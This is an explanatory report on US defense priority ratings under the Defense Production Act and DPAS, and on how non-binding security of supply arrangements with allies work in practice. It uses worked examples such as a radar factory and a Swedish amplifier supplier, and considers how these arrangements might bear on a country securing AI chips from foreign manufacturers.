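# Security of supply arrangements and priority allocation across allied defense industries

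## What are priority orders and security of supply arrangements for?

A priority order is one that a government can move ahead of others in a manufacturer's queue. In a security of supply arrangement, two governments state that each will help the other's urgent defense orders through its own country's factories. Both exist because armed forces buy much of their equipment from companies that also have other customers. In a war or an emergency, the forces want more equipment than those companies had planned to make, and they want it sooner.

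A factory that can build 100 radar sets a month might have contracts to deliver 150 in June, 50 each to an airport operator, a foreign navy and the home country's army. Contract law mostly determines what the factory owes the customers it fails to supply on time, and does little to determine which customers those are. Without outside direction, the factory's manager will choose, probably by considering the penalty clauses and which customers are likely to buy again.

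A priority order takes that choice away from the manager. If the army's order has priority, the army gets its 50 sets in June and the other two customers split the rest. The factory still builds 100 sets, so the priority only changes whose order is late.

An allocation goes further, because the government decides how to divide the output. It might assign 60 of June's radar sets to the armed forces, 30 to airports and 10 to buyers abroad. It could also divide inputs this way, such as the copper that the radar factory and other users need.

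The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the US government both powers. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025), a Hudson Institute memo, uses copper to explain the priority power. If an arms manufacturer needs the metal, suppliers fill its order first and commercial buyers wait. President Truman said the new law would "make sure that defense orders have top priority" and that the government could now cut back civilian production that used up critical materials, which is a form of allocation. The two powers still have separate procedures. The Interior Department's December 2026 rule on energy supplies under the act has one process for rated orders (orders that carry a US priority rating) and another for allocation orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). The department may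 not use allocation to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market unless the Secretary makes written findings and the President approves them. This caution is understandable because allocation can cut off a whole class of customers, while a priority only delays particular ones.

Neither power adds machines or workers to a factory. The act provides for expansion separately, through government loans and purchases that pay companies to add capacity. The government pushed hard for expansion in the early 1950s, and US aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million tons by 1954, according to Schadlow.

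### Security of supply

Priority orders and supply arrangements are meant to give a defense ministry what is usually called security of supply. *The Security of Defense Trade with Allies* (Hasik, 2021), a study for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, defines this as the conviction that the goods and services a government needs to meet its security commitments will be available when its foreign and military policies call for them. This conviction is a judgment about the future, and a ministry can base it on a full warehouse, a domestic factory, or trust in another government.

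A government can back that judgment with law inside its own borders, but mostly not abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) explains that the DPA has no legal authority outside the United States, and neither does the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the Commerce Department regulation that applies the DPA's priority powers to industrial goods. Suppose the army's radar needs a component from a foreign plant whose order book is also full. The rating on the radar order obliges the radar factory but not the component maker, which has its own customers and answers to its own government. The American buyer has a contract, but Hasik points out that commercial contracts rest on legal regimes that do not cross borders without national consent. A lawsuit would at best bring money, long after June.

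The foreign government can also be the obstacle, and Hasik describes two ways this happens. In a crisis, domestic demand may crowd out export orders, sometimes because the government requires it. The supplying country may also refuse the export license because it objects to how the buyer plans to use the goods.

One way to secure supply is to buy everything at home. In 2020 the US House of Representatives considered requiring all components of major defense programs to be American-made by 2026, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Hasik objects to such rules because of their cost. Specialized foreign suppliers are often cheaper or better, some of their products are very hard to copy, and rebuilding whole supply chains at home uses money that could have bought equipment. Small countries hardly have this option, since they cannot make everything their forces would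 need in a crisis.

Bilateral Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs) are a much cheaper answer. The Department of War, as the US defense department now calls itself, describes a two-way system in which it may request priority delivery from companies in partner countries, and the partners may request the same from US firms. The arrangements are not legally binding, so their value is open to argument. Hasik interviewed officials who had worked with them and some who had signed them, and took a middle view. Nobody can do much to enforce the arrangements outside the United States and Canada, which might suggest that they mean very little, but governments kept signing them for decades. Hasik reads them as signals of an existing close relationship that officials can draw on when a delivery goes wrong. If that reading is right, an arrangement is about as dependable as the relationship between the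 two governments.

### From the Korean War to nineteen partners

Congress modeled the DPA on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had let the executive branch direct industry during the Second World War. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945. The Korean War began in June 1950, and the new act followed on 8 September. It originally also let the President requisition property, cap prices and wages, and force settlements in some labor disputes, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953 and kept the ones over priorities, allocations and new capacity (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). The act lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress had done so 53 times by 2023, sometimes late. The act expired in October 1990 and Congress renewed it only in August 1991, with retroactive effect, so the whole Gulf War took place during the lapse. A law of December 2025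 moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and federal departments were still writing new rules under the act in December 2026.

Canada was the first partner. The present US-Canadian memorandum dates from 1998, but its antecedents go back to 1950, the year of the DPA. The Netherlands signed an arrangement in 1978 and Sweden in 1987. Italy, Finland, Australia, Spain, the United Kingdom and Norway followed between 2003 and 2018, bringing the total to nine. Since then, Germany has become the nineteenth partner, according to the Kaiserslautern American's *DOD, German Ministry of Defence enter into security of supply arrangement*. Other newcomers include Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and Singapore. Taiwan is not a partner, although Hasik suggested adding it in 2021, along with Japan and Mexico.

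### Why the question arises for AI

Advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialized chips, and no country makes those chips alone. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced processors. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processors fast enough to keep them busy. Japan supplies photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that do the finest printing. A country that led in AI and wanted to expand its computing quickly would be ordering from manufacturers in all four places that already have plenty of customers.

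Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this dependence as an objection to its own thesis. The thesis is that a leader in AI, most likely the United States or China, might come to produce nearly all of the world's output. The objection is that no country could make semiconductors by itself without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips alone.

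The orders would be larger still in what some researchers call an industrial explosion, a hypothesized period in which AI and robots make physical production grow much faster than it ever has. They argue that production today depends on human workers, whom factories can't make. If AI could do the mental work and robots the physical work, factories could build more workers as well as more machines, and growth would enable further growth.

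In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast such an economy could grow if it put its output back into machinery, including robots. Binder calculated that physical output would double roughly every year, whereas doubling now takes decades.

Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a six-month delay at the start leaves output about 30 percent lower on any later date than it would otherwise have been. The delays would probably come early. In Binder's account of the build-out, investors bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce, and electricity generation takes about four years to double. Under those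 conditions, order books fill up and a place at the front of the queue becomes very valuable.

Forethought expects most manufacturing in the early years of such a boom to take place outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. That would leave the leader dependent on foreign plants when speed matters most. The essay also gives a reason to think the leader could manage without formal promises. A country with more than half of world output could get good terms by credibly threatening to stop trading, or it could build up its own suppliers gradually and accept slower growth for a while. Either course takes time, though, and the country would first have to reach that share of world output.

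This is a forecast, and Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. Current robot production is mixed evidence. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, with output doubling only every eight years, and about 16,000 humanoid robots, with output doubling every six months from a very small base. Researchers also disagree about whether an early lead would last. RAND, the US policy research institute, describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the advantage disappears, and another in which the leader's position becomes permanent. The supply question arises even without the full explosion, because a leader that only wanted to double its data centers quickly would still be ordering from the same few manufacturers.

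### Three test cases

Whether allies would put the leader's orders first depends largely on the crisis. The arrangements should work most easily in a war that the allies fight together, because they share an enemy, their publics accept some sacrifice, and the orders are plainly for defense. Even so, countries in the same war tend to run short of the same things. The 2026 war with Iran ran down American munitions, including interceptor missiles, and in June President Trump turned to the DPA to increase supplies, as The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports. An ally under missile attack would want those interceptors too. An AI leader's chip orders would also have to compete with orders for weapons that contain chips, and a defense ministry might well put the weapons first.

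An AI race without a war fits these arrangements less easily. The leading country wants large numbers of processors and chipmaking machines, and the buyer may be a private company. Washington could probably describe the orders as defense. Congress has widened the DPA's definition of national defense to include energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents have used the act for baby formula and solar panels. But an allied ministry is free to read a non-binding arrangement more narrowly. It would be asking its own companies to put these orders ahead of those from good customers, perhaps including customers in the rival country, for something its voters may not consider an emergency.

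The last case is a crisis in which the ally needs the same goods or opposes their use. In March 2020 the Swiss and Austrian governments complained that Germany was seizing surgical masks at its borders. In April the United States banned most exports of masks and medical gloves under the DPA, the same statute that gives American buyers their security of supply, and exempted Canada and Mexico ten days later. Opposition to the buyer's purpose has also stopped deliveries. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany banned arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which held up French weapons with German parts inside.

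With AI, an ally might have both motives, wanting the chips for its own data centers and disliking what the leader intends to do with them. If the leader aimed to outgrow every other economy, as in the scenario Forethought examines, an ally that gave the leader's orders priority would be helping to make itself irrelevant, unless it had good reason to expect a share of the gains.

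## How does the US system move one order ahead of another?

A short code on the purchase order, such as DO-A7, sets the priority of the army's radar order. "DO" is the rating, and "A7" identifies the program the order supports, here electronic and communications equipment. A supplier in the United States that receives a properly rated order must normally accept it, schedule it to meet the delivery date, and put the same rating on its own orders for parts. These duties come from DPAS, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

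The system operates in peacetime as well as in war. According to BIS's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course for companies, the defense department rates about 400,000 contracts a year. Most of those ratings probably don't delay other orders, since the supplier would have delivered on time without them.

### Who may rate an order

The DPA gives the priority power to the President, who has delegated it to six departments by type of goods. Agriculture handles food, Energy handles energy, Transportation handles civil transport, Health and Human Services handles health supplies, and Defense handles water. Commerce handles everything else, from steel and machine tools to chips and radar sets, and DPAS covers only the goods Commerce handles. A program that urgently needs both fuel and steel may therefore have to deal with two departments.

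A rating needs two approvals. A cabinet secretary must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense does this for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for nearly everything else. BIS must also authorize someone to use ratings for the program. It has given standing authority to the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and to the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government.

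Private companies and foreign governments can also place rated orders, but only with written permission. A company may not rate its own orders just because its project seems to fit an approved category, according to BIS's FAQ, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*. An AI company that wanted priority for data-center equipment would have to persuade a cabinet secretary to approve it before suppliers had to prioritize its orders.

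The higher DX rating is much harder to get because only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can currently approve its use. The restriction makes sense, because if every order had a DX rating, the rating would not move any of them ahead of the others.

The order itself must contain four things:

- the rating with its program symbol
- a required delivery date
- the signature of someone authorized to sign rated orders
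- a statement that this is a rated order certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the DPAS regulation

"As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. If an order lacks any of the four required elements, the supplier must treat it as an ordinary order, with no preference under DPAS, and should ask the customer for a complete version. This applies even if BIS has issued a letter of authorization.

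### Accepting or refusing

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. Orders for emergency preparedness can set a much shorter limit. A supplier that does not yet know whether it can meet the delivery date must send its best estimate within the same period. Suppliers may not accept an order on the condition that their materials arrive.

The supplier also may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. This gives the army only limited protection, because the act does not permit price controls unless Congress authorizes them. If a shortage has doubled the price of radar sets for everyone, the army pays double too.

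A supplier cannot turn down a higher-ranking order because lower-ranking orders have filled its order book. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* requires a supplier to refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet, or one that would interfere with orders of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted. The supplier must then offer the earliest date it can meet.

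The regulation lets the supplier choose whether to refuse an order in some other cases. The supplier may turn down a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or one (other than the US government) who makes the same item. It may also refuse if it does not supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years. DPAS therefore gives the army a claim on what a factory already sells, so a radar factory can decline an order for missiles.

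The statute is broader than the regulation on this point. Section 101(a) of the act lets the President require acceptance from "any person he finds to be capable" of performing the contract, which could include a firm that has never made the product. In March 2020 President Trump told the health secretary to use the act to make General Motors (GM) accept contracts for ventilators. GM was already preparing to build them with a medical device company, so the case did not settle how far a President could go in making an unwilling firm enter a new line of business.

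### How the schedule changes

Suppose the radar factory makes 100 sets a month and has three orders for 100 sets each, all due at the end of this month. An airport operator's unrated order arrived first, then the army's DO order, and then a DX order for a missile-warning program. Without ratings, the factory might fill them in the order they arrived.

| Order (100 sets each, all due in month one) | Delivery, first come first served | Delivery under DPAS |
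|---|---|---|
| Unrated, airport operator | Month one | Month three |
| DO, army | Month two | Month two |
| DX, missile warning | Month three | Month one |

Under DPAS, the DX order takes all of this month's output. That makes the army's order late, but it still goes ahead of the airport's unrated order, so the army gets month two's output and the airport waits until month three. If the airport's sets are already boxed on the loading dock, the factory has to divert them. The delays total three months under either schedule.

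This result is the same whichever order arrives first, but the factory sends different letters. If the factory had accepted the DX order before the army's order came in, it would have had to refuse the army's date and offer month two. In the table, the army's order arrives first, so the factory accepts the army's date and then has to notify the army of a delay.

Now suppose the factory has an unrated order for 100 sets due in month one and another due in month two, and the army places a DO order for 100 sets due in month three. The factory builds them in date order and every customer gets its sets on time. The DO order displaces nothing, because a supplier must change its schedule only when a rated order would otherwise miss its date. Neither a DO nor a DX rating would get the army its sets any sooner.

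A bigger order, however, can delay orders due in earlier months. If the army wants 200 sets by the end of month three, the factory must start on them in month two, and the unrated order due that month slips to month four.

Because the delivery date strongly affects which order goes first, a buyer has a reason to request an early one. The regulation forbids using a rating to get items earlier or in larger quantities than needed. But the buyer usually knows its needs far better than the supplier does, and a supplier with 15 days to answer will struggle to dispute them.

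### When everyone has a rating

Ratings do little to rank one defense order against another. If a factory has accepted two DO orders and cannot deliver both on time, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, or the one received earlier if both are due on the same day. A new DO order cannot displace one the factory has already accepted.

This matters because the defense department routinely rates its contracts. In an ammunition plant, nearly every order may be a DO order, so the rating gives a new one little advantage. A DO rating helps far more at a plant that sells mostly to civilians, where a small military order can move ahead of almost every other order. American chipmakers are probably closer to the second case, at least for products that the armed forces buy in small quantities.

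To get ahead of other military customers, munitions buyers need a DX rating or direct help from the government, called special priorities assistance. Anyone may request this help, including a subcontractor. Officials can help a company place a rated order, press a supplier to deliver sooner, or decide between conflicting orders. BIS can also issue a directive, an instruction to a particular firm that takes precedence even over DX orders. If the missing item is outside Commerce's jurisdiction, the request goes to the department responsible for it.

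### Passing the rating down the chain

The radar factory must use the army's rating when it orders components for the army's sets, because it cannot deliver on time if its suppliers fill other orders first. Its amplifier supplier must do the same when it orders chips. The requirement continues down the supply chain to the raw materials, but it stops at the US border.

At every step the new order needs the same four elements. If the amplifier supplier leaves the rating off its chip order, the chipmaker must treat that order as ordinary, and so must every supplier further down. The radar factory may learn of this only when the amplifiers are late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that firms misunderstood how ratings pass down the chain.

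The official numbers also raise some doubt about how far down the supply chain contractors pass ratings. The defense department rates 400,000 contracts each year, and BIS estimates that contractors place about 400,000 rated orders with their suppliers. That is about one order per contract, which seems low when a single weapon can have hundreds of suppliers. This may be partly because many of the contracts are for simple goods that come straight from stock. It is also partly because small orders do not need a rating.

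A firm may leave the rating off a small order if it can get timely delivery without it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) set the cutoff at $50,000 or half the federal "simplified acquisition threshold", whichever was larger. Agencies may use quicker buying procedures for contracts below that threshold. The cutoff was $125,000 when the threshold was $250,000. In October 2025 the government raised the threshold to $350,000, half of which is $175,000. A firm can still rate a smaller order if it needs to, for example when the lack of a cheap part could delay an expensive radar.

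The rules also let a buyer place a rated order for the smallest batch on sale if the supplier sells only in batches larger than the buyer needs. If new parts won't arrive in time to fill a rated order, the factory must use parts from its own stock, including those it was saving for other customers. It can then use a rated order to replace them.

As a significant exception, a contractor may not normally use its customer's rating to buy production equipment, or materials for expanding its plant, without specific authority. The radar factory can use its rating to get amplifiers ahead of other buyers, but not to get the machine tools that would let it build 150 sets a month. A government that wants more output has to authorize ratings for the equipment separately.

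### Penalties and claims

A supplier that willfully breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, which is presumably deterred more by the prison term and the risk of damaging its relationship with its biggest customer.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) also protects a supplier from claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply with the act. The airport operator's contract has a delivery date and perhaps a penalty clause, and the factory will deliver two months late. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with a rule or order under the DPA. This defense holds even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

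Eastern Air Lines tested this protection by suing McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered dozens of jets late during the Vietnam War, when military orders had priority. A jury awarded the airline about $25 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict, partly because it thought informal government requests for priority could also excuse a delay and the trial judge had been too strict about them.

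Section 707's protection from liability has limits. If the factory made the airport wait so that it could build the army's month-three order in month one as a favor, the airport could argue that the regulation had not required the delay. According to BIS, the protection also does not cover a foreign subsidiary that honors a rating as company policy. Even where the protection applies, the airport bears the cost of the delay, because section 707 does not compensate it.

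### Controlling the civilian market

A rating can make civilian buyers wait without any special finding by the President. The act sets a stricter test for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under section 101(b), the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The written findings in the Interior Department's new energy rule serve the same purpose.

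The test does not apply if the army's supplier places a rated order for 50 tons of copper, even though a maker of household wiring gets its copper late. It would apply if the government decided how much copper the wiring, car and construction industries could each have. However, rated orders large enough to take most of the country's copper would affect the wiring maker much as an allocation would, and the statute gives no figure at which rated orders become an allocation.

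The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the test more broadly, presenting these findings as a condition for using the priority and allocation powers at all. But section 101(b) requires them only for controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The narrower reading also fits practice, because the defense department could hardly rate 400,000 contracts a year if each needed a presidential finding about scarcity.

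Commerce adopted its allocation procedures in BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). Under them, it can order a firm to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, tell a firm to stop making one thing or to divert materials to another, or set the maximum quantity of a material for a particular use. Reserving capacity would be useful in a sudden crisis. If the radar factory had half of its June capacity in reserve, it could take the army's order without breaking its promise to the airport.

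### The law in December 2026

Most of the act's powers, including priorities and allocations, were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended them to 11 December through section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). The law took effect when the President signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It also generally bars the defense department from using the new money to start making new items or to raise production rates above those of fiscal 2026.

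The next funding bill is the obvious place for another extension. On 7 December, four days before the deadline, negotiators still had no deal on the bill, Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget*.

A lapse would not remove every power to rank orders. The priority power for maximizing domestic energy supplies, in section 101(c), does not depend on the expiry date. The Code of Federal Regulations also lists other laws as authority for DPAS, including the Selective Service Act, which has its own provision for compulsory defense orders. These other laws may help the army somewhat, but they would help much less with a civilian program, such as a power grid or a data center, that qualifies only through the DPA's broad definition of national defense.

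Sections 707 and 708 are both permanent. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with each other under government supervision, and President Trump relied on it when he turned to the act for munitions in June 2026. In a memorandum to Secretary Pete Hegseth on 11 June, he found that conditions existed which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 708 requires this finding before the government can bring companies together to work out an agreement.

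The memorandum therefore made it possible for competing manufacturers to plan production together, for instance by sharing information about a scarce component, but it did not rate any orders or move them ahead of others. Manufacturers have a defense against antitrust claims if they keep to an approved agreement. Choosing joint planning over ratings was reasonable, since another rating adds little in a plant where most orders already have one.

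A longer-term bill would narrow the priority power. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to 30 September 2031, but would let the President use Title I, the part on priorities and allocations, only to address one of three situations:

- a national emergency that the President has declared
- a natural disaster that the President has declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
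- a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined

The President can currently give an order priority just by considering it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the change to this standard could restrict how the executive branch uses the power to prioritize orders.

The effect of the restriction would depend on what counts as addressing an emergency. Presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in force, many of them as the basis for sanctions, and renew them every year. A lenient reading would let the defense department attach its routine ratings to one of these. Under a strict reading, a peacetime contract for replacement trucks probably would not qualify. A President who wanted priority for chips in an AI race without a war would probably have to declare an emergency about the race itself,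 which is legally easy but might alarm the allies whose factories the United States also needs.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

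## What do the bilateral arrangements promise, and how is a request made?

DPAS applies to factories in the United States, whoever owns them. A German-owned plant in Ohio must accept and schedule rated orders like any other American plant. According to BIS's FAQ, an Ohio company's subsidiary in Germany has no such duty, even when the parent has a rated order and needs the subsidiary's parts to fill it. Likewise, a Taiwanese chipmaker with plants in Arizona and Taiwan must prioritize rated orders only in Arizona.

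Suppose the army's radar needs an amplifier that only a Swedish company makes, and the company has no free capacity until autumn. To get the amplifiers by June, the radar factory needs the Swedish government's help. The SOSA between the two countries explains how to request it.

### What the United States and Sweden agreed

The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Ändring 2 i överenskommelsen den 16 juli 1987* (2006), or "Amendment 2 to the agreement of 16 July 1987", contains the full text in English. The two governments signed it in June 2003 as an annex to an older memorandum on defense procurement.

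Under the US-Swedish arrangement, each government "will provide reciprocal priorities support". The US defense department will arrange for the Swedish defense ministry and Swedish contractors to put priority ratings on their orders to American suppliers, who must then comply under American law. Sweden's defense ministry will set up a voluntary code of conduct for Swedish companies and "use its best efforts to facilitate" American requests, but the companies can decline them.

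The annex covers almost anything a defense program might need, including raw materials, components, services, technical information and construction materials. It excludes "commercial end items commonly available in the country of the supplier", which would rule out an ordinary delivery van but not an amplifier built for a military radar. A standard industrial part is harder to classify, because it may be on sale to anyone in Sweden but is arguably not an end item if it goes into another product. Hasik found that all nine arrangements in existence in 2021 excluded generally available commercial items, and that some also excluded construction materials without explaining why.

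The two governments agreed that priority systems should not make up for poor planning or replace normal contracting. They also said they "do not wish to undermine" companies' contracts with other customers. That assurance is odd in an agreement about priority, since moving one order forward in a full factory always delays another. It probably reassured Swedish industry that requests would be rare.

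In a crisis, the most important provision would be the one that gives each government the last word on whose orders come first in its own country's factories. The other government agrees in advance to accept that decision. If the Swedish and American armies both want June's amplifiers from a Swedish factory, the Swedish government decides who gets them. The US government has the same right over a factory in Ohio.

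Either government can end the annex by giving the other six months' notice. That is long enough to finish many deliveries already under way, but much shorter than the time it takes to build a new source of supply. The annex does not mention export licenses, so an order with priority at the factory could still be held up at the border.

### "Best efforts" and "good offices"

According to Hasik, European ministries mostly promise to use their "good offices" or "best efforts" to get companies to cooperate. "Good offices" is a diplomatic term for informal help in settling a dispute. Under the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs text, the ministry must use its best efforts when the Americans ask for priority, and its good offices only after a Swedish company has refused.

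When a company intends to refuse a request, the Swedish government reviews the case and hears from both the company and the Pentagon. If the ministry thinks the refusal is reasonable, the company keeps its place in the scheme, and the ministry helps it by working with the Pentagon "to resolve any remaining difficulties". If the ministry thinks the refusal is unreasonable, it asks the company to take corrective action, and the company risks suspension or removal from the scheme if it does not.

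### Whether the arrangements are binding

Hasik reports that all the arrangements include a statement that they are not binding under international law. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *日本国防衛省とアメリカ合衆国国防省との間の防衛装備品等の供給の安定化に係る取決め* is the Japanese text of its arrangement with the Pentagon. In the preamble, the two ministries set out principles they intend to follow and recognize that they do not mean the document to be legally binding. Much of the rest of the preamble matches the Swedish one almost phrase for phrase, so the Pentagon probably works from a template.

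The Swedish annex, however, has no such statement. Hasik found that only the Swedish and Dutch arrangements are between governments, while the rest are between ministries or departments. The Swedish annex also has a clause on entry into force, and Sweden published it in its official series of international agreements. A lawyer could make a fair case that it binds both countries.

The missing clause matters less than it might seem, because winning that case would not get the radar factory many amplifiers. Sweden would have to consult and use its best efforts, which it could do by making some phone calls, and it could still decide the final priorities on its own territory. The annex provides only for consultation, with no court or arbitrator.

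Officials have described the newer arrangements in similarly cautious terms. The United States and Germany "commit intent to support one another's priority delivery requests", and Germany receives "some assurances" under DPAS, according to the Kaiserslautern American. The Estonian defense investment agency described Estonia's arrangement as voluntary for both sides, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia signs arrangement on security of supply in defense field with US* (2023).

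### Codes of conduct

A SOSA is between governments, so a ministry that cannot compel its companies needs another way to get them to take part. Most partners are supposed to use a code of conduct, under which companies voluntarily pledge to give priority to US defense orders when asked.

The Swedish version is the *Code of Conduct* (2007), which the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) agreed on with the country's defense industry association four years after the governments signed the annex. The annex had called for a code that would require companies to "do all they reasonably can" to give preference to Pentagon contracts. The code is weaker, requiring a company that receives a request to use its "reasonable endeavor to agree on terms and conditions", which is closer to a duty to negotiate than a duty to deliver.

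An American buyer may have to pay for priority in Sweden. Suppose that moving the American amplifiers forward makes the Swedish company late for a foreign navy, which can then claim a $200,000 penalty. Section 707 would protect an American supplier in the same position, and the navy would bear the cost of the delay, but the code offers no such protection. The Swedish company can instead ask the American buyer for full compensation, including the $200,000, and can decline the request for priority if the buyer won't pay. Rated orders in the United States can cost more too, because BIS allows a supplier there to include in its price the extra costs of meeting the delivery date.

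A Swedish company may also worry about losing the navy as a customer. If a request would "seriously imperil" such a relationship, the company can ask FMV to act as an "honest broker", and FMV must consider the company's long-term viability. A company that can't meet an American request must propose an alternative.

FMV can only caution or suspend a member that breaks the code, and companies that never join can still win Swedish defense contracts. The main reward for joining is that the Pentagon counts membership in a company's favor when security of supply is an important issue in choosing a supplier. This matters a good deal to companies that sell mostly to the American military but very little to those that sell mostly to phone makers.

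Members may give similar pledges to other governments. If two of those governments want the same month's output, the code has no rule for ranking them.

Few companies had signed codes when Hasik counted in 2021. The Italian list, last revised in January 2016, had 63 firms. The undated British list had only eight, although British industry has much wider and deeper ties to the United States. Finland and Sweden were the only other countries with published lists. The same four countries had codes in the Department of Defense's 2012 list, *Security of Supply*, so no other country had added one in nine years.

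The Netherlands and Norway now have codes and lists of firms, and Spain has a code but no list, according to the Department of War. The department's page shows no code for the other eleven SOSA countries. They include Australia, which signed in 2011, and Denmark and Estonia, which committed in 2023 to setting up codes. The page also shows none for Japan and South Korea, whose factories an AI leader would need.

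A country without a code may still have taken other steps. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's guide for companies, *日米間における装備品等の安定供給の相互保障の枠組み*, invites Japanese firms to register. It says the ministry will share their details with the US government and major American contractors, which may bring them business. It also warns that the ministry may ask them for voluntary help, such as an earlier delivery.

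### An American order in Sweden

The radar factory's request goes first to the Pentagon. BIS handles most disputes over rated orders inside the United States, but it refers companies that need help from a SOSA country to the Pentagon official in charge of DPA priorities. A program manager or a subcontractor can also make the request, so the army does not have to.

The Pentagon sends the request to FMV, with a copy to the Swedish defense ministry. FMV decides whether the contract qualifies for priority under the Swedish scheme. If it does, the amplifier company and the radar factory negotiate a new delivery date and a price for it. The amplifier company should also use its "best commercial efforts" to write suitable terms into its contracts with its own suppliers. If one of those suppliers is in Germany, the Americans would probably have to make a separate request to the German ministry.

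If the company does not belong to the Swedish code, the Department of War asks Sweden's defense ministry to request that the company join the code or give the order priority anyway. The published lists therefore show which companies have promised help in advance. Others may still agree, but the ministry has to persuade them first.

None of these steps has a fixed deadline. The Swedish company has to respond "in a timely manner", whereas an American supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order. The annex describes priority assistance in Sweden as "ad hoc". That may work well for one batch of amplifiers, when an FMV official can call the company's chief executive, but it would be slow for several hundred requests in the first month of a war.

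### A Danish order in Ohio

To place a rated order for 20 radar sets with a factory in Ohio, the Danish defense ministry would need written authorization from BIS. BIS grants authorization case by case, and only if the purchase is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense of the United States. Section 700.57 of the DPAS regulation covers most foreign buyers, and section 700.56 covers Canadians.

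The Danish request passes through two American departments. Defense.info's *Working Allied Defense Supply Stockpiles* (2023) describes a process in which the Pentagon acts and Commerce adjudicates. According to the announcement about Germany, the Pentagon determines whether the program qualifies, and Commerce authorizes the rating. Denmark's acquisition agency, whose director signed the arrangement according to the International Trade Administration, would therefore first have to convince the Pentagon that Danish radars help defend the United States. The Pentagon would then sponsor the request at Commerce.

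If Commerce approves, the Danes place a rated order, and the Ohio factory must treat it like any other rated order. A DO rating ranks the Danish order equally with most of the Pentagon's, so the rating would do little to speed up delivery from an ammunition plant.

So Denmark can get a legal claim on a factory in Ohio, while the arrangement leaves the United States to rely on persuasion in Denmark. But two American departments must both agree before Denmark gets its claim. In a shortage, the officials deciding whether to sponsor the Danish order would work for the same department that is trying to fill the American army's orders.

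Companies can benefit too. The Japanese ministry's guide gives the example of a Japanese manufacturer that is late delivering equipment to the country's armed forces because American parts have not arrived. The ministry can ask the Pentagon for priority on those parts, which may end the delay.

Any foreign entity can make a request under the DPAS regulation, with or without a SOSA, although SOSA partners get some preference, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of the benefit of a SOSA may be speed. After South Korea signed, a Pentagon spokesperson told VOA Korea (*미 국방부 “한국 요청시 방산물자 공급 처리 시간 대폭 단축”*) that the arrangement was "likely to significantly reduce" the time needed to process Korean requests. The spokesperson added that the department does not track how much these requests shorten delivery times on average.

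### Why Canada is different

Canada has a 1998 memorandum instead of a SOSA. It is between the US Commerce Department and the Canadian department in charge of public works and government purchasing. An American company that needs priority in Canada sends Form BIS-999 to BIS, though it can also go through the Department of War.

The bigger difference is that Canada has a priorities system much like DPAS, with legal authority over its own defense industry. Hasik found nothing similar in any other partner country in 2021. If the amplifier company were in Ontario, the Canadian government would not have to rely on a voluntary code. Canada also has exemptions from some American arms export controls, which remove another possible delay. The Congressional Research Service attributes this closeness partly to how the two countries' industries became integrated during the Second World War and the Cold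 War.

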